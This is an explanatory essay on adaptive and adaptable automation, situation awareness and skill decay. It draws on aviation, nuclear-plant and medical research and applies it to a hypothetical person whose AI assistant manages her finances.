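# Adaptive and adaptable automation as models for keeping people engaged when AI assistants decide for them

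## Levels of automation and who sets them

Adaptive and adaptable automation both allow a machine's share of the work to change while people use it. The machine itself can make that change in an adaptive system, but only the person can in an adaptable one. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, developed both ideas for people such as pilots and air traffic controllers, who supervise machines that do much of their job and have to step in when something goes wrong. The same design choice comes up now that people hand everyday decisions to AI assistants, programs that act on requests in ordinary language.

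Suppose a woman tells such an assistant to run her finances from now on. It reads her bank statements, pays her bills and moves whatever is left into savings. After a year she no longer knows what she spends on insurance and would struggle to do her own tax return. Perhaps some of the work should come back to her. The company that built the assistant could decide how much, and when, before she ever uses it. The assistant could decide, returning a task when its records show that she has stopped opening her statements. Or she could decide, in which case nothing would change until she asked.

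Most of the research on this choice concerns operators, the trained people who run or supervise automated systems, such as pilots and plant controllers. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) described a growing class of jobs that give operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". The woman with the assistant is a principal, the person or group on whose behalf an AI system acts. Nobody trained her to supervise the assistant, she has no shift during which she must watch it, and the money is her own. Findings about operators may or may not hold for her.

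### The ten-step scale

To decide how much work to give back to people, we need some measure of how much the machine has taken over. The level of automation is how a task is divided between the machine and the person, from fully manual to fully automatic. The best-known scale goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Sheridan restated the scale in 1987, and Prinzel's *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design* (2003), a NASA memorandum, reproduces that version. The table paraphrases its ten steps and applies each to paying an electricity bill.

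| Step | Who does what | Paying the electricity bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything without help | She reads the bill, logs in and pays |
| 2 | The computer lays out all the options | It lists every account and every date she could use |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few | It shows two combinations of account and date |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option | It suggests the current account on the 14th, and she makes the payment |
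| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It pays once she taps "yes" |
| 6 | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | It pays unless she objects within a day |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person | It pays and sends her a receipt |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only on request | It pays, and she finds out if she asks |
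| 9 | The computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to | It pays and reports only the payments that its own rules single out |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | It pays, reports nothing and takes no instructions |

Steps 2 to 4 differ in who comes up with the options, steps 5 and 6 in whether the person has to speak up to allow the action or to stop it, and steps 7 to 9 in what the person hears afterwards. The numbers therefore rank the steps but don't show how far apart they are. If she ignores her phone, the money stays in her account at step 5 but leaves at step 6. For somebody who has stopped paying attention, that is probably the largest jump in the table.

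According to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), designers had traditionally given each task either to the person or to the machine, and researchers began to discuss intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved.

### Four stages of a task

"Running my finances" involves several kinds of work, so a single level of automation describes it badly. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four stages, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting on the decision. The woman's assistant might collect every statement and forecast next month's balance on its own, suggest a transfer to savings, and leave her to make the transfer.

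Real systems have uneven profiles of this kind. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, give the example of THAAD, an American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, which automates the first three stages to a fairly high level and the fourth only slightly, so that a person controls execution. A flight-simulator study with twelve professional pilots, *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), used the same split in its partial automation condition, where the computer found and identified a target and the pilot kept final control over releasing the weapon. Under full automation, the computer did all of this without any input from the pilot.

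In *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, a joint retrospective by Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), Wickens combines level and stage into one "degree of automation", which rises with higher levels and later stages. This is convenient, but it can hide a difference that shows up in experiments. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which participants matched friendly units to enemy targets on a simulated battlefield. Some had an aid that listed the possible pairings with facts such as distances and left the choice to them. Others had an aid that ranked all the pairings, gave the top three, or gave only the best one. The aids were right either 80 or 60 percent of the time.

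In the battlefield simulation, when the aids were right, those that recommended a choice helped more than the one that only listed facts, and the single best answer helped most. When the aids were wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of recommendation, including the ranked list, but did not fall with the list of facts. The harm was greater at 80 percent reliability than at 60, presumably because people had less reason to doubt the more reliable aid. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo attribute the difference between recommendations and facts to people continuing to weigh the options when they have only the facts. They recommend high automation for gathering and analysing information, and a moderate level for deciding unless the machine is perfectly reliable. The simulation can't show how large the effect would be in a household budget, but it is a good reason to ask which stage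 is automated before asking how much.

### Static, adaptive and adaptable

Level and stage describe how a task is divided between person and machine at a given moment, but not who can change that division. Prinzel reports a consensus that adaptive automation can fall anywhere from step 3 to step 9 on the ten-step scale.

In static automation, the designer sets a level that does not change in use. This was the original approach. Hancock and colleagues recount that specialists after the Second World War divided functions between people and machines once, at the design stage, and that the best-known guide was Paul Fitts's 1951 list of what each does better. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo summarise an experiment by Hilburn and colleagues on military air traffic controllers. In its static condition, a program that worked out good descent paths for aircraft stayed on however much traffic there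 was.

In another condition, the same program came on only when traffic density passed a threshold. This is adaptive automation, in which the system can change the level of automation by itself during use. The event or measurement that causes the change is called the trigger. Besides traffic, it can be the operator's performance or a bodily signal such as brain activity.

In adaptable automation, only the person changes the level of automation during use. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues gave participants flight-like tasks, including keeping a target on track by hand. Some participants could press a button to hand the tracking to the computer for ten seconds.

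Adaptive and adaptable automation both respond to the same complaints about static automation, that operators come to rely on it too much, lose skill and lose track of the situation. If the system sets the level of automation, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo argue, the person may not be able to predict what it will do, and people who are proud of their manual skill may resent a computer that decides when they get to use it. If the person sets the level, the system is more predictable, but managing the automation becomes an extra task, which may need doing just when the person is busiest.

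Researchers disagree about what "adaptive" means. In Scerbo's 2001 scheme, as described by Bailey and colleagues, a system is adaptable when the user starts the changes and truly adaptive when both the user and the system can start them. Prinzel likewise writes of control that pilot and system share. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo reserve "adaptive" for changes that the system makes, as does Johnson in a 2025 conference paper. The glossary of the US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) similarly defines adaptive automation as automation that changes its level automatically. Bailey and colleagues in effect tested this narrower kind, because in their adaptive condition a computer switched the tracking task according to the participant's brain signals.

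The disagreement matters when both the person and the system can start a change in the level of automation. In Scerbo's scheme, this is the model case of adaptive automation, but the narrower definitions don't clearly classify it as adaptive or adaptable. From here on, a system is adaptive if it can change the level by itself, whether or not the person can too, and adaptable if only the person can.

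*The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* calls the power to switch automation on and off "invocation authority" and notes that person and computer may share it through suggestions and approvals. Under the test above, an assistant that proposes to take over a task and waits for a yes is adaptable, while one that goes ahead unless somebody objects is adaptive.

### Three senses of engagement

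Researchers and designers often defend these systems by arguing that they keep people engaged. Engagement can mean at least three things: attention (following what happens), competence (being able to take over) and authority (actually deciding).

In the laboratory work, "engagement" mostly means alertness. The brain-signal system in the Bailey experiment calculates an "engagement index" by dividing the strength of the faster beta waves in the brain's electrical activity by the combined strength of the slower alpha and theta waves. It updates the index every two seconds, using the latest twenty seconds of data. Somebody could score high on this index without knowing how to fly the aircraft or having any say in where it goes.

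In a hypothetical family, an assistant manages the mother's money. The mother decides how much goes to charity and whether to sell the flat, but she does not read the statements and could not balance the accounts. Her son reads every alert the day it arrives, but he has no power over the money and would not know how to manage it. Her daughter, an accountant, could take over tomorrow but has not looked at the finances since the spring. Only the mother has authority, only the son pays attention, and only the daughter has the competence to manage the money. It would be equally fair to say that the family is engaged with the mother's finances or that it is not.

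A person can have authority over a task without having authority over its level of automation. A THAAD crew controls the launch, but the system's designers chose to leave that step to the crew. Bailey and colleagues isolated authority over the level by pairing each participant who had the button with another who had none. The partner's tracking task switched between manual and automatic on exactly the same schedule, so both did the same work at the same times, but only one of them had any control over when it switched. Adaptive and adaptable automation differ first of all in who has authority over the level. Their effects on attention and competence have to be tested by experiment, because they don't follow from the definitions.

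### Two hard cases

Suppose the woman's assistant has paid her bills for months, then hands one back because the supplier's website requires a code from her phone. The automation level for that bill has dropped from step 7 to step 1 without her asking, so the assistant is adaptive under a literal reading of the definition.

An assistant that asks for help because it is stuck does not seem to be an example of adaptive automation. An adaptive system reallocates work that the machine could have gone on doing or could have taken on sooner. In the adaptive condition, the controllers' descent program stayed off in light traffic, although it could have run. The stuck assistant could not have continued its work. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a simulation that used the same distinction. An unmanned ground vehicle stopped at obstacles and requested help from its operator, whichever form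 of automation the participant had. The researchers used "adaptive" only for a condition in which target-recognition software came on when the participant's accuracy in spotting changes on a map fell below 50 percent.

An assistant that returns a task only because it is stuck counts as static automation that has reached its limit. An assistant that could have gone ahead with a payment but stops because its confidence in it has dropped below a set threshold is adaptive. The two can look identical from the outside, but the difference matters somewhat for engagement. A stuck assistant returns the task once the work has become difficult, whether or not the person is ready, and it has done nothing in the months before to keep her ready.

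The other case is a setting that users can change but never do. The assistant has a page where the woman can choose, for each kind of payment, whether it asks her first, but she has never opened it. The assistant is adaptable by definition, since only she can change the level. Because she has never used that authority, it works like a static system in daily use and will presumably have the same effects on her attention and skill.

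The effect of leaving a setting alone depends on where it starts. Bailey and colleagues cite studies by Lee and Moray and by Riley, which found that operators overwhelmingly prefer to keep manual control even when they could automate a task. If a system starts out manual, an operator who never touches the switch keeps doing the work by hand and, if anything, has too much of it. The woman started with everything handed over, so never touching the setting leaves her with no work to do. A trial of an adaptable system is therefore hard to interpret unless it reports the starting level and how often people changed it. Bailey and colleagues counted button presses, so they could compare participants who pressed the button often with those who seldom did.

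## The out-of-the-loop performance problem

After watching a machine do a job for an hour, a person may be slow to notice when it goes wrong, work out what to do and take over. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. The "loop" is the cycle of checking the state of things, acting on it and seeing the result. Once a machine does the task, the person no longer acts and may not be watching either.

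Operators can fail partly because they have lost skills, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983, but those who keep all their skills can also fail if they don't know what is happening. This knowledge is called situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. A driver who has it sees brake lights ahead, understands that traffic is slowing and expects to stop.

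### How people lose track

People tend to check a machine less as they come to trust it, and they become complacent when they check it less than its reliability warrants. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, write that complacency usually arises with highly reliable automation, which people readily trust. Their example is an airliner that crashed on take-off from Detroit in 1987, killing all but one person on board. The crew had not set the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that give extra lift at low speed, and the system they relied on to warn them failed.

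The woman is complacent only if she checks her assistant's payments less often than its record and the sums at stake justify. If it has paid five hundred bills correctly, going through every one would waste her time. A missed fault doesn't prove complacency, because somebody who sensibly samples one payment in ten will miss about nine in ten isolated errors.

People do not always look away when a machine takes over. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings on partly automated cars as mixed, with only some studies recording a marked rise in glances away from the road. People can also miss things without trusting the machine too much. Kaber and Endsley distinguish complacency from failures of vigilance, in which an operator overlooks a critical event after monitoring for a long time.

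An operator who keeps watching an automated system may still take in less than one who does the task. Someone planning a route from a map compares roads and remembers why one is better, while someone approving a computer's route only has to find nothing wrong with it. Kaber and Endsley call the second person a passive information processor, who follows what another controller does and accepts or rejects it.

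Automation can also keep people from getting information they need. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated so well that the pilot did not know about the problem until it could no longer compensate. The jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. A pilot flying by hand would probably have felt the aircraft pulling to one side.

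Designers need to know which of these causes harms performance most. If people stop looking, an alarm or occasionally handing the task back to them, as some adaptive systems do, might be enough. If they look but no longer take in what they see, more alerts would do little.

### Stopping the simulation to ask questions

Researchers can find out what an operator knows by freezing a simulation at a random moment, blanking the screens and asking questions. They might ask an air traffic controller which aircraft is lowest (perceiving), which ones are too close together (understanding) and which will need a new heading in the next few minutes (foreseeing). They compare the answers with what was happening at the time. Mica Endsley developed the best-known version, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique.

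The method shows what people knew before anything went wrong, which they may not be able to reconstruct accurately afterwards. But it interrupts the work, so it is hard to use in a real control room. It also measures only what people remember. A controller who remembers few altitudes but knows exactly where to find them would score poorly, perhaps undeservedly.

Endsley and Kiris used questions of this kind in a 1995 experiment on navigation decisions. Participants worked with an expert system, a program that uses stored rules to make recommendations, at one of five levels of automation. At the first level, people decided without help. At the second, the system gave advice and they decided. At the third, the system decided but needed their consent to act. At the fourth, it acted unless they vetoed its decision. At the fifth, it decided and acted without them. The expert system then failed,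 and participants had to make the decisions themselves.

After the failure, people who had worked under full automation took longest to decide, and those who had kept some part in the decisions lost less time. Lower situation awareness went with slower decisions. People under automation could report the basic facts about as well as those who had decided by hand, but they understood less of what the facts meant for the task.

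Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause. If people had stopped looking, or if the system hadn't shown them the information they needed, they should have done worse on the basic facts too. The inference seems reasonable, though the experiment was too short to show the effects of months of growing trust.

### When the computer chooses and when it acts

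On this account, people should stay aware if they keep making the decisions, but a later experiment by Endsley and Kaber complicates that. They described it in a 1997 paper (Kaber and Endsley) and reported it in full in 1999, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*.

In an experiment by Endsley and Kaber, thirty students tried to eliminate boxes of different colours and sizes before they reached the centre of a screen. The students gained points for each box they eliminated and lost points for each one that reached the centre. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so they had to choose. Endsley and Kaber split the task into monitoring the screen, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and assigned each part to the student, the computer or both. This produced ten levels of automation, which are different from the ten on Sheridan's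 scale.

Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times and the student had to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the simulation froze three times for questions. If Endsley and Kaber spread the trials evenly, each level had only about six trials with failures and six with freezes.

While everything worked, students dealt with the most boxes when the computer helped carry out their choices but left the choosing to them. One of the two best levels was "batch processing", in which the student planned and queued boxes for the computer to eliminate. After a failure, batch processing was among the worst levels, because students took longer to regain control and then dealt with fewer boxes. Kaber and Endsley suggest that planning the queue drew students' attention to future boxes and away from the present state of the screen. Passive processing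 can't easily explain their slow recovery, since they had made every decision themselves.

Students' answers to the questions showed that they understood the state of the task better when the computer selected the option, or shared in selecting it, than when they selected it themselves. They even understood it better under full automation than when they worked entirely by hand. Kaber and Endsley's explanation is that students who didn't have to choose had more time to look.

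At a level called "automated decision making", the computer helped generate options, selected one and carried it out. Students working at this level showed better understanding but recovered badly when the automation failed. They knew which boxes mattered and how far the work had got, but this didn't prepare them to take over. Situation awareness, at least as these questions measured it, is therefore an imperfect indicator of readiness to take over.

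The students had nothing else to do with the time the computer saved them. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of research on drivers, reports that drivers who turn to other tasks become less aware than manual drivers, both in highly automated cars and with cruise control that adjusts speed to the traffic ahead. Someone who hands her finances to an AI assistant so that she can think about something else is more like these drivers than like the students.

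### Eighteen experiments together

Single experiments of this size can give conflicting results by chance, so Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey statistically combined the results of 18 of them in a 2014 meta-analysis. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, a measure that combines level and stage. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings matched. Tau is +1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if they are exactly reversed and 0 if there is no consistent relation. The table gives the average tau values.

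| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved performance while the automation worked but worsened it when the automation failed. Wickens has called this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. The benefit is clearer than the harm. Of the nine experiments that measured performance after a breakdown, five found that more automation made performance worse, three found practically no relation and one found an improvement. Five experiments found that more automation reduced situation awareness, four found no effect and two, including Endsley and Kaber's, found a gain.

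The effect was stronger in six experiments that compared automation for analysing information with automation for choosing an action. The average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. This fits the battlefield simulation described earlier, in which wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong facts. But only two of these experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is much less reliable than it looks. Onnasch and colleagues cautiously advise keeping people at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions when taking over matters a great deal.

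The method is also rather coarse because it ranked two conditions as tied unless their difference was statistically significant, so a small experiment could easily score 0 even if automation had a real effect. Most of the participants were students working on tasks they had only just learned.

### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study how crews run nuclear plants, doubt that the trade-off holds for professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and none of those four found that awareness fell as automation rose. But only one of them, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown. It found no relation between that performance and the level of automation, which is thin evidence for either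 side.

Jamieson and Skraaning also reviewed their own experiments in a presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018). In one from 2009, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power while operators stepped in if something failed. The researchers found 17 cases in which operators had probably lost track and 127 in which they were in the loop. After experts had reviewed the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected drop in performance was absent. However, the level of automation was high throughout, so the experiment couldn't show whether operators would have done better with less of it.

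The most direct test is *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). In a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room, eight licensed crews used a computer system that guided them through procedures for testing the plant's pressure relief system. They used four versions, from manual to highly automated, and a valve failed to close in each scenario. Awareness rose with automation instead of falling, and Jamieson and Skraaning found none of the expected effects on workload or on how crews handled the failure.

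Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment did not test their claim ("DOA" is the degree of automation). Their main objection is that the valve that failed was part of the plant, while the procedure system kept working. A system that helps people manage faults could well help more when it does more. In a proper test, the procedure system would suggest a wrong step or stop working.

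They also objected to the measure of awareness, a questionnaire that asked operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Eight crews may be too few to detect a difference in handling failures, and the experiment did not measure routine performance for comparison. Finally, the operators did report more out-of-the-loop difficulty with more automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts, and Wickens and colleagues think that Jamieson and Skraaning gave this too little weight.

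In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning respond to each of the five objections and say that the critique misrepresents them on one point. They still warn designers that there is little evidence for the trade-off in complex work.

The objection about the valve seems right, but the result still has some use. Operators are in the control room partly to deal with stuck valves, so a plant designer should care that automating more of the procedures didn't make them noticeably worse at it. The result is weak evidence about what happens when the automation itself is wrong, which is the case that should worry somebody whose assistant pays the wrong person. The objection to the questionnaire also seems right, and it greatly weakens the finding that awareness rose. It is still unclear whether experts are protected from the trade-off, because nobody in this exchange has measured what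 licensed crews do when the automation they rely on gives them bad guidance.

### Watching without foreseeing

It is still unclear whether the woman with the assistant is "in the loop" if she knows what it has done but not what it will do next. Suppose she reads every alert on the day it arrives and knows her balance and which bills have been paid. A roofer's invoice is due on Friday, and her current account doesn't have enough to cover it. She doesn't know whether the assistant will take the money from savings, let the account go overdrawn or hold the payment back.

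The user perceives what is going on and may well understand it, but her situation awareness is incomplete because she can't foresee what comes next. Although she is highly vigilant and not complacent, she will discover the assistant's mistakes only when they happen.

It is less clear that she is out of the loop. SA Technologies, Endsley's company, lists two separate problems in slides on automation and awareness. One is keeping track of the state of the system and the automation. The other is understanding the automation, which people may fail to do because it is complicated or because they have a wrong idea of how it works.

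The slides give the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 on its approach to Strasbourg as a possible case of confusion about what the automation was doing. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant a much shallower angle of 3.3 degrees. Pilots who made that mistake could watch their instruments closely and still expect the wrong descent.

One way to tell the two problems apart is to ask whether doing the work by hand would have helped. If the woman had paid her own bills this month, she would have noticed the roofer's invoice weeks ago and put money aside. To that extent, she is out of the loop, and taking back some of the work would help. But paying bills by hand would not teach her which account the assistant uses when its rules conflict. To learn that, she needs to see the rule or a list of the payments the assistant intends to make this week.

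The alerts she reads carefully only report payments that have already gone out, much like the activity logs that people read when they oversee AI agents. In the freeze test, someone would stop her on a random Wednesday, take away her phone and ask what will leave her account by the weekend, and from which account. She would have to guess, though she would do well on every question about last week.

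## Loss of skill through disuse

If the woman got her phone back on that Wednesday, she could look up the week's bills and answer every question within ten minutes. But she used to fill in her own tax return, and after a few years of leaving it to the assistant she no longer remembers which expenses count. Looking at her accounts wouldn't bring that knowledge back. She would have to work through a return again, slowly and probably with mistakes.

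People can lose and regain situation awareness within minutes. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, writes that operators who run a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. Skill decay, the loss of an ability through disuse, usually takes months, and reversing it takes practice. An operator back from a year's leave might understand what the plant is doing after half an hour but still control it badly.

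The woman's nephew, who has had an assistant since his first job, can't do a tax return either, but he never learned how, so he hasn't lost a skill. She probably needs a refresher, while he needs teaching. To show that someone has lost a skill, researchers need to know how good that person was before, whereas they can show that someone never gained it by comparing him with people who learned without an assistant.

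*Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* gives the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 as a case of skill degradation. The airliner stalled over the Atlantic after its automatic system detected faulty airspeed readings and handed control to the crew. But the article quotes the accident report as naming "the absence of any training, at high altitude, in manual aeroplane handling" as a contributing cause. That describes a skill the pilots had not been taught, rather than one they had lost through disuse.

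### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the practice people need for the work it leaves them. Her reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when something unusual goes wrong.
2. Taking over requires manual skill, to steady the process, and cognitive skill, to work out what is wrong.
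3. Both fade without use. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they only develop this kind of knowledge by acting on it and seeing the result.
4. A process that needs a person to step in is probably behaving abnormally, so the operator needs more skill than usual just when disuse has left less.
5. The better the automation works, the less often anybody has to step in. The most successful systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

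Calling a more experienced colleague doesn't solve the problem, because the colleague will be out of practice too. Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators. She wrote that the automated plants of her day were run by former manual operators and were "riding on their skills", which their successors could not be expected to have.

The third step most needs evidence, and Bainbridge did not measure anyone's decline. She relied partly on studies that compared experienced operators with beginners. Experienced operators brought a process smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments, while beginners made the output swing back and forth around the target. She inferred that an expert who has only been monitoring may perform like a beginner again. Such an operator would also struggle to tell whether a swing came from a fault in the process or from their own clumsy correction.

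The argument also holds only if somebody has to keep the process going. Bainbridge says the machine should shut itself down where stopping is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight can't do that, so its pilots need to stay able to fly it.

Her main remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If a plant's owners found that idea laughable, she wrote, they would have to provide practice on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce unforeseen faults, so she thought training for extreme situations should teach general problem-solving rather than set responses to particular faults.

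### What pilots keep and what they lose

Some of the best evidence on the third step comes from pilots. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots had kept most of their ability to scan the instruments and move the controls, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

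Airline pilots fly regularly, but with a lot of help from automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested sixteen working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, in a full flight simulator. The pilots flew with the automation on and with different parts of it off. They also had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, and to deal with faulty instruments after the researchers had secretly disabled the warning system. The table gives some of the results.

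| Skill | Error without the automation | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Steering by hand from the basic instruments | Left the assigned course while approaching the airport area | 1 of 48 courses |
| | Strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in the same phase | 7 of 48 speeds (4 of 48 with the autopilot) |
| Navigating by radio beacons | Failed to tune in the beacon | 1 of 16 pilots |
| | Misjudged the point for breaking off the landing | 7 of 16 pilots |
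| | Flew the wrong heading after breaking it off | 6 of 16 pilots |
| Dealing with a faulty altimeter | Failed to notice that something was wrong | 0 of 16 pilots |
| | Did not check the other altimeters | 5 of 16 pilots |
| | Strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude | 12 of 16 pilots |

The pilots' steering held up fairly well, although they missed far more target speeds in the hectic minutes after breaking off a landing. Only one of the sixteen completed the navigation tasks without a significant error. Nearly all could still operate the beacon equipment, but they made their mistakes later, when they had to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

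This partly confirms Bainbridge's third step. Casner and colleagues describe the manual skills as rusty and the cognitive skills as much weaker. Managing a household's money is almost entirely cognitive, so if the pattern carries over, the woman is losing the kind of skill that fades faster.

Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they had to infer that skills had declined. For beacon navigation the inference is fairly strong, since all sixteen pilots reported thorough early training and none reported recent practice. It is weaker for faulty instruments, which some pilots may never have handled well. Three of the sixteen did not report considerable early training in handling puzzling readings, and pilots who had practised this in their airline's refresher courses did no better than the rest.

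About every two minutes, the researchers also asked pilots what was on their minds. Pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time with the flight computer on and 5 percent of the time when they navigated without it. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots who follow what the automation does keep their skills better. But pilots whose minds wandered may instead have made errors because they paid less attention during the test, and a correlation among sixteen people can't separate the two explanations.

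*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a later study, looked at the effects of time away from flying altogether. It compared eight pilots with recent experience, eight who had last flown 6 to 12 months earlier and eight who had last flown 12 to 24 months earlier. Factual knowledge of how the flight computer and autopilot work seemed to fade most, while knowledge of the standard flight profiles lasted. Half the pilots had trouble setting up a holding pattern, in which an aircraft circles while it waits, but this was unrelated to how long they had been away. The groups were small and not randomly assigned, so the study is a rough guide to what fades and provides little evidence of how fast.

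### Advice on flying by hand

Regulators have long limited the time a pilot can go without flying. According to Casner and colleagues, American pilots could go almost two years and still fly by sight without passengers, but only six months if they wanted to fly on instruments, which is more mentally demanding. Limits like these don't help a pilot who flies every week with the autopilot on.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took up that problem after an analysis of flight data showed an increase in manual handling errors. Its *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand at suitable times, such as when they had little else to do. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), which lists the Casner study as related guidance, advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand from time to time, and possibly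 entire flights.

In both the 2017 alert and the longer *Flightpath Management* (2022), the FAA lets the captain decide on each flight whether to fly by hand, considering things like weather, traffic and the crew's experience. It warns airlines against blanket rules such as never flying by hand at night. It also warns against hand-flying quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

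The advice to practise hand flying has no legal force, but US rules do require airline pilots to fly certain manoeuvres by hand in training, including recovery from a stall. European regulators are more cautious about hand flying with passengers on board. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, also recommends practice but advises airlines to assess carefully when it is appropriate. It reports that some European airlines require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude.

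An autopilot that pilots can switch off is adaptable automation, and many airlines already let pilots do this when Casner and colleagues ran their study. Eleven of the sixteen pilots said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off but kept on the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. Only two at least sometimes turned everything off, and none practised with the beacons. Being allowed to practise was not enough, at least for the skills that had faded most. An outside rule or an airline's policy can give pilots a reason to practise when neither they nor the automation would initiate it.

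Some operators choose manual control without encouragement. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

The FAA has reason to be cautious about quotas, since none of this research established how much practice is enough. Captains will mostly choose to fly by hand in easy conditions, which is sensible with passengers on board, but accidents tend to happen in harder ones. The 2022 circular links hand-flying errors in abnormal events to weak cognitive skills and recommends unexpected scenarios in the simulator. Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots could also keep these skills by following the automation more actively, but doubted whether people can stay focused on a system that seldom fails.

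### People who work and learn with AI

The best-known evidence that AI help can erode an established skill comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out suspicious growths on the screen. Doctors then did some examinations with the software and some without. In examinations without it, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before the software was introduced and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the three months after. All nineteen doctors were experienced, having each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

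The study was observational and had no comparison centres that went without AI. Colonoscopies, including those done with AI, also rose from 795 before the change to 1,382 after it, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Even if the software caused the fall, three months seems quick for doctors this experienced to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may have got used to waiting for the software to point things out and searched less carefully. In that case the problem would be attention more than skill, and a few weeks without the software might fix it. The study could not test this, but the difference matters to a hospital deciding whether to retrain its doctors or change how they use the software.

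Doctors in other fields are looking to aviation for a remedy. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* proposes that surgeons maintain their ability to work without AI and that training programmes test it periodically.

The randomised experiments mostly concern people who are still learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned classes, with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, to practise mathematics with their usual materials alone, with an ordinary chatbot as well, or with a chatbot designed to give hints instead of answers. Compared with students using only the usual materials, practice scores were 48 percent higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127 percent higher with the hints. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised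 without one, while those who had received hints did about as well.

Programmers show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 50 percent on average and the others 67 percent. Within the AI group, people who asked for explanations tended to do better than people who let the assistant write the code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may have been more likely to ask for explanations.

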